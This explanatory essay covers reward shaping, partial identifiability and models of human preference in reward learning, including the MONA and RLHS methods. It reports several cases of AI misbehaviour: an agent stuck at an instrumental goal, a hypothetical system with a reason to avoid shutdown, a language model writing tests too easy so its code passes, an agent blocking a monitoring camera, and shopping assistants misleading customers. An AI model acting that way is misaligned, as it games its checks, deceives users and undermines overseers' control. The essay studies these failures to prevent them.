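Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with the potential as its estimate of each state's value. So people's judgements can safely serve as a first guess at the values. If they are wrong, the agent may learn more slowly, but it will still be learning to achieve the original goal. The ideal potential is the true value, because every state then has a value of 0 under the new rewards and the agent can find the best action by looking only one step ahead.

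The theorem implies that we can't always infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. An agent that gets 10 for opening the door and 0 for waiting acts just like one that gets 0 for opening and −1 for waiting. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the potential as credit that the agent has already received for reaching a state. We can't learn how much credit to subtract by watching the agent. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out all the changes to a reward that leave the best policies the same, and so how much ambiguity remains with different kinds of data.

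The ambiguity matters when the agent gets a new option. Suppose someone offers to buy the key for 5, and selling it would also end the problem. An agent that gets 10 for opening the door should refuse. If we had guessed the rewards 0 and −1 from its behaviour and added 5 for selling, our copy of the agent would sell.

### How little value it takes

Marklund and colleagues show how badly things can go when a reward includes even a small share of value. Their example has three states:

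- The *common state* has reward 0. When the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and moves to the instrumental goal.
- The *instrumental goal* has reward −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
- The *terminal goal* has a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

The person wants the highest long-run average reward, so the agent should always move on. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, this earns 19/17 (about 1.12) per step. The worst policy is to stay at the instrumental goal forever, which earns −1 per step.

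The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value, because the terminal goal is one step away. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the instrumental goal is worth 16.8 and the terminal goal 18.9. Now suppose the agent maximises a mixture with weight 1 − β on the true reward and β on the value. The extended version of the paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), gives the condition under which the agent stays at the instrumental goal. For some choices of M and ε, it works out as follows:

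| M | ε | Best true average | Agent gets stuck if β exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/15 | 1.12 | 12.6% |
| 100 | 1/100 | 0.97 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1.00 | 0.2% |

For any fixed β above 0, however small, the agent provably ends up with the worst possible average if M is large enough and ε small enough. After visiting the terminal goal, the agent has to spend about 1/ε steps in the common state before it can try again. At the instrumental goal, it can collect a little false reward at every step.

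The theorem covers only this example, but Marklund and colleagues suggest that two features make other environments vulnerable too. The first is having high-reward states that the agent can't visit often, and the second is having states with high value but low reward that the agent can visit as often as it likes. The example with the key has both, since the agent can open the door only once but can hold the key forever.

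Marklund and colleagues take their evidence from a real system, a set of programs that Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 to play Atari games with rewards learned from human judgements. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to finish the level. The trained program climbed to the top rung and stayed there, and the learned reward was high as it climbed. This fits the explanation well. In *Private Eye*, a program kept moving back and forth under a suspect's window, but Marklund and colleagues attribute part of this behaviour to a different fault, because the learned reward also seemed to include credit for nearly catching the suspect.

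They also imagine an AI therapist for patients who wash their hands compulsively. Human therapists ask such patients to hold off for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI therapist that got credit for each short success, but none after a cure, might keep asking for just one minute. In another of their cases, a person wants a system to shut down, and the system gets credit for steps towards shutting down, which gives it a reason to stay on and keep taking those steps.

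These cases are hypothetical, and Marklund and colleagues accept that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact weighted average of reward and value. The therapist's developers would also notice the problem and fix it, though they might then find another like it.

### What do people compare?

Programs often learn a reward by showing people two short histories and asking which they prefer. To interpret the answers, the program needs a model of how people choose. Three models give each history a different score:

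| Model | Score of a history |
|---|---|
| Summed reward | Σ r |
| Cumulative advantage | Σ [Q(s, a) − V(s)] |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r + V(last state) |

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. The action's *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s), is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. In all three models, if one history scores d more than the other, the person chooses it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is 50% for d = 0 and 88% for d = 2.

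Models of human preference usually assume that people compare histories by summed reward, which ignores where a history leads. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares a car speeding towards a brick wall with one that has just escaped a crash with a scrape. Summed reward is higher for the first car, because only the second has been damaged so far. In another example, every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its goal. Two steps in the wrong direction have the same summed reward as two steps in the right one, so the model predicts that people will choose between them at random. The cumulative advantages are −4 and 0, and a model based on these predicts that 98% will choose the right direction.

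Knox and colleagues proposed modelling people's choices with cumulative advantage instead of summed reward (they use its negative, which they call regret). They proved that unlimited choices made this way would reveal a reward with the same best policies as the true one. Choices based on summed reward don't guarantee this. Their model also predicted the choices they collected from people in a grid world better than summed reward did.

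If people choose by value or advantage, a program that assumes they choose by summed reward will learn the wrong reward. Marklund and colleagues prove this for people who choose by bootstrapped return. Suppose a person only compares pairs of single steps that start in the same state. The reward in the first state is the same for both steps, so the person's choice depends only on the values of the two states reached. The program treats these values as rewards, and with enough data its learned reward equals the value plus a constant. In the three-state example with ε = 1/15, an agent that maximises this learned reward gets stuck at the instrumental goal whenever M is above 1.08.

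Mistaking advantages for rewards is safer. In the key example, opening has an advantage of 0 and waiting has an advantage of 9 − 10 = −1, the same rewards we got by using the true value as the potential. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that this holds in general, so using exact advantages as rewards leaves the best policies unchanged. They suggest this partly explains why learning from human choices works as well as it does.

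But learned advantages contain errors, and small errors can matter when the advantages are added up. Suppose the program learns 0.2 for opening the door and 0.05 for waiting. An agent that takes the action with the highest advantage opens it. An agent that treats the advantages as rewards can get 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5 by waiting forever, so it waits. Knox and colleagues found that errors cause this problem only if the highest learned advantage in some state isn't 0, and that the damage depends on how much reward the agent can collect by going round in loops. They recommend choosing the action with the highest advantage directly.

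### Separating goals from beliefs

Another weakness of cumulative advantage is that it relies on the person being right about the world. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot in a corridor with a treasure to its right. Someone who wrongly believes that the left end connects to the right end may prefer a history in which the robot goes left. A program that assumes cumulative advantage and knows that the left end is a dead end can explain this preference only by concluding that the person wants the robot to be on the left.

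Under bootstrapped return, the program learns two functions from the choices, a reward r and a value V. The false belief gives the left end a high V but doesn't affect r. The program can separate r from V by comparing histories that end in the same state, because V then cancels. In the key example without discounting, we could ask someone to compare opening the door with having already reached the end. The scores are 10 + V(end) and V(end), so the program can learn the reward of 10 from the choices, whatever the person believes the key is worth.

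Cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return predict the same choice between two histories if the histories start in the same state, chance plays no part, and the person's values are correct. Each history's two scores then differ only by the value of the starting state, which is the same for both histories. Some of the evidence from real choices that supports cumulative advantage may therefore also support bootstrapped return.

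The models can disagree when the starting states differ. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step it takes until it reaches its treasure. One robot starts ten steps away and takes two steps towards it. Another starts three steps away, takes one wrong step and comes back. Cumulative advantage favours the first robot by 2, because it made no mistakes. Bootstrapped return favours the second by 5, because it ends much closer to its treasure. People can probably judge either way, depending on whether we ask which robot did better or which result they prefer. Knox and colleagues also suspect that people's training and the wording of the question influence their choices.

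Marklund and Van Roy justify their model with two axioms:

- **Reward representation.** The person's preferences between gambles over endless histories fit some reward function. One gamble is at least as good as another if the difference between their expected discounted rewards has a limit of at least 0 as the discount factor approaches 1.
- **Alignment.** The person has some picture of the future, made up of a policy and a model of the world. They prefer one short history to another exactly when they prefer the gamble that begins with it and continues according to this picture.

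According to the alignment theorem, if both axioms hold, some reward r and value V together explain the person's choices between short histories. In every such pair, r also expresses the person's preferences between endless gambles. The choices therefore reveal what the person wants even if their picture of the future is completely wrong.

The proof subtracts the long-run average reward that the person expects from the reward at each step. Because it subtracts the same number every time, this doesn't change which endless gamble is better. But the average must be the same wherever the history stops, so the second axiom also requires that, in the person's picture, the starting state has no effect on how often each state occurs in the long run.

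That condition rules out irreversible outcomes that make a lasting difference. Suppose someone believes that a preserved valley will give a reward of 1 every year forever and a developed one will give 0. Under the first axiom, any history that ends with the valley preserved is better than any that ends with it developed, whatever happened before. No finite V can express this, because a long enough run of rewards before the development would outweigh any finite difference in V. People's judgements about extinction, or the permanent loss of a species, are likely to have this form. The condition does allow an end that comes sooner or later in every imagined future, as in the key example.

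Marklund and Van Roy weaken the condition by adding an imaginary state with no rewards, where every history goes after it stops. This resolves a conflict with the second axiom that can arise when someone chooses by summed reward alone and so gives every last state a value of 0. The same method seems to work for anyone who gives the last state a finite value, so the theorem also covers a person who thinks of the developed valley as simply "1,000 worse". But the theorem then depends on the person not taking "forever" literally.

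The experiments used two simulated people on a five-by-five grid. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. One knew that the walls were solid. The other believed that the robot could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so thought that all the corners were good places to be. The program learned from their choices between pairs of random histories, each three steps long, that ended in different squares. After roughly 15,000 choices, its estimate of the reward had a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It recovered the same goal from both people. Learning was slower when the simulated people put more weight on value, and faster when both histories ended in the same square.

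That is a lot of choices for a grid with only 25 squares. The simulated people also chose exactly as the model says, so the experiment tests whether the method works under its own assumptions, not whether real people fit them. Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens when the assumptions are wrong. The table shows whether unlimited data would reveal the person's goals:

| How the person chooses | Program assumes summed reward | Program assumes cumulative advantage | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
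|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | If beliefs are correct | If beliefs are correct | If beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest of the three assumptions because it does at least as well as the others in every row. But if people judge how well an agent acted and are wrong about how the world works, none of the three models recovers their goals, and the robot in the corridor would still go left.

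### Using foresight or waiting for hindsight

A designer who can't separate goals from beliefs can still limit the damage by changing how the agent uses the judgements. In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", 2025), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind have an overseer rate each action, taking into account how useful it is likely to be later. They train the agent to maximise only the rating of its current step. In the key example with γ = 0.9, an overseer would rate opening at 10 and waiting at 9, so the agent opens the door. An agent that added up the same ratings, discounted by γ, would expect 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90 from waiting forever.

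In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. Ordinary training rewarded the model when its program passed, so the model learned to write tests that were too easy. With MONA, an overseer rated the tests when the model wrote them, and passing them later didn't affect the reward for writing them. In another experiment, an agent pushed boxes into a hole, and a camera was used to stop it after the first one. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera so that it could push in more boxes, but MONA prevented this.

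MONA doesn't recover the overseer's final goals. If the overseer wrongly believes that the corridor connects at both ends, the robot will go left. The agent also can't learn a long plan whose early steps look useless to the overseer, even if the plan is excellent. The agent can still learn to fool the overseer within a single step.

Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach in *RLHS* ("reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation"), asking for a judgement only after the evaluator has seen what happened next. Waiting for real consequences is slow, so a language model simulates them. Their main test was a shopping assistant. Suppose a customer would value a television at 10 if it had a certain feature and at −5 otherwise, and the assistant falsely says that it does. If the customer is 90% sure that this is true, the advice seems worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5 before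 the purchase, but it turns out to be worth −5. An honest answer that leads to no sale is worth 0 both times, so the lie scores higher than the honest answer only when the customer judges it before the purchase.

Liang and colleagues found that assistants trained on immediate feedback learned to mislead customers. In a study with real people, assistants trained on simulated hindsight were better at helping them get what they wanted and received higher satisfaction ratings.

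Hindsight lengthens the history in the bootstrapped return, so more of the score comes from rewards and less from the evaluator's forecast. With a discount factor of 0.9, a forecast that is off by 5 after ten simulated steps changes the judgement by only 0.9¹⁰ × 5 ≈ 1.7. But the simulation may also be wrong, and its errors can add up as it gets longer, as they do when an agent searches with a learned model. The evaluator must still forecast anything that happens after the simulation stops.

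An evaluator who judges in hindsight can also reward luck. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying 100. An evaluator who sees it win will rate buying it at 99, although on average it loses 0.9. Averaging over many simulated outcomes would fix this, but it would not help if the consequences change what the evaluator wants. For example, a sailor who has heard the Sirens and stayed on their island would say that going there was a good idea.
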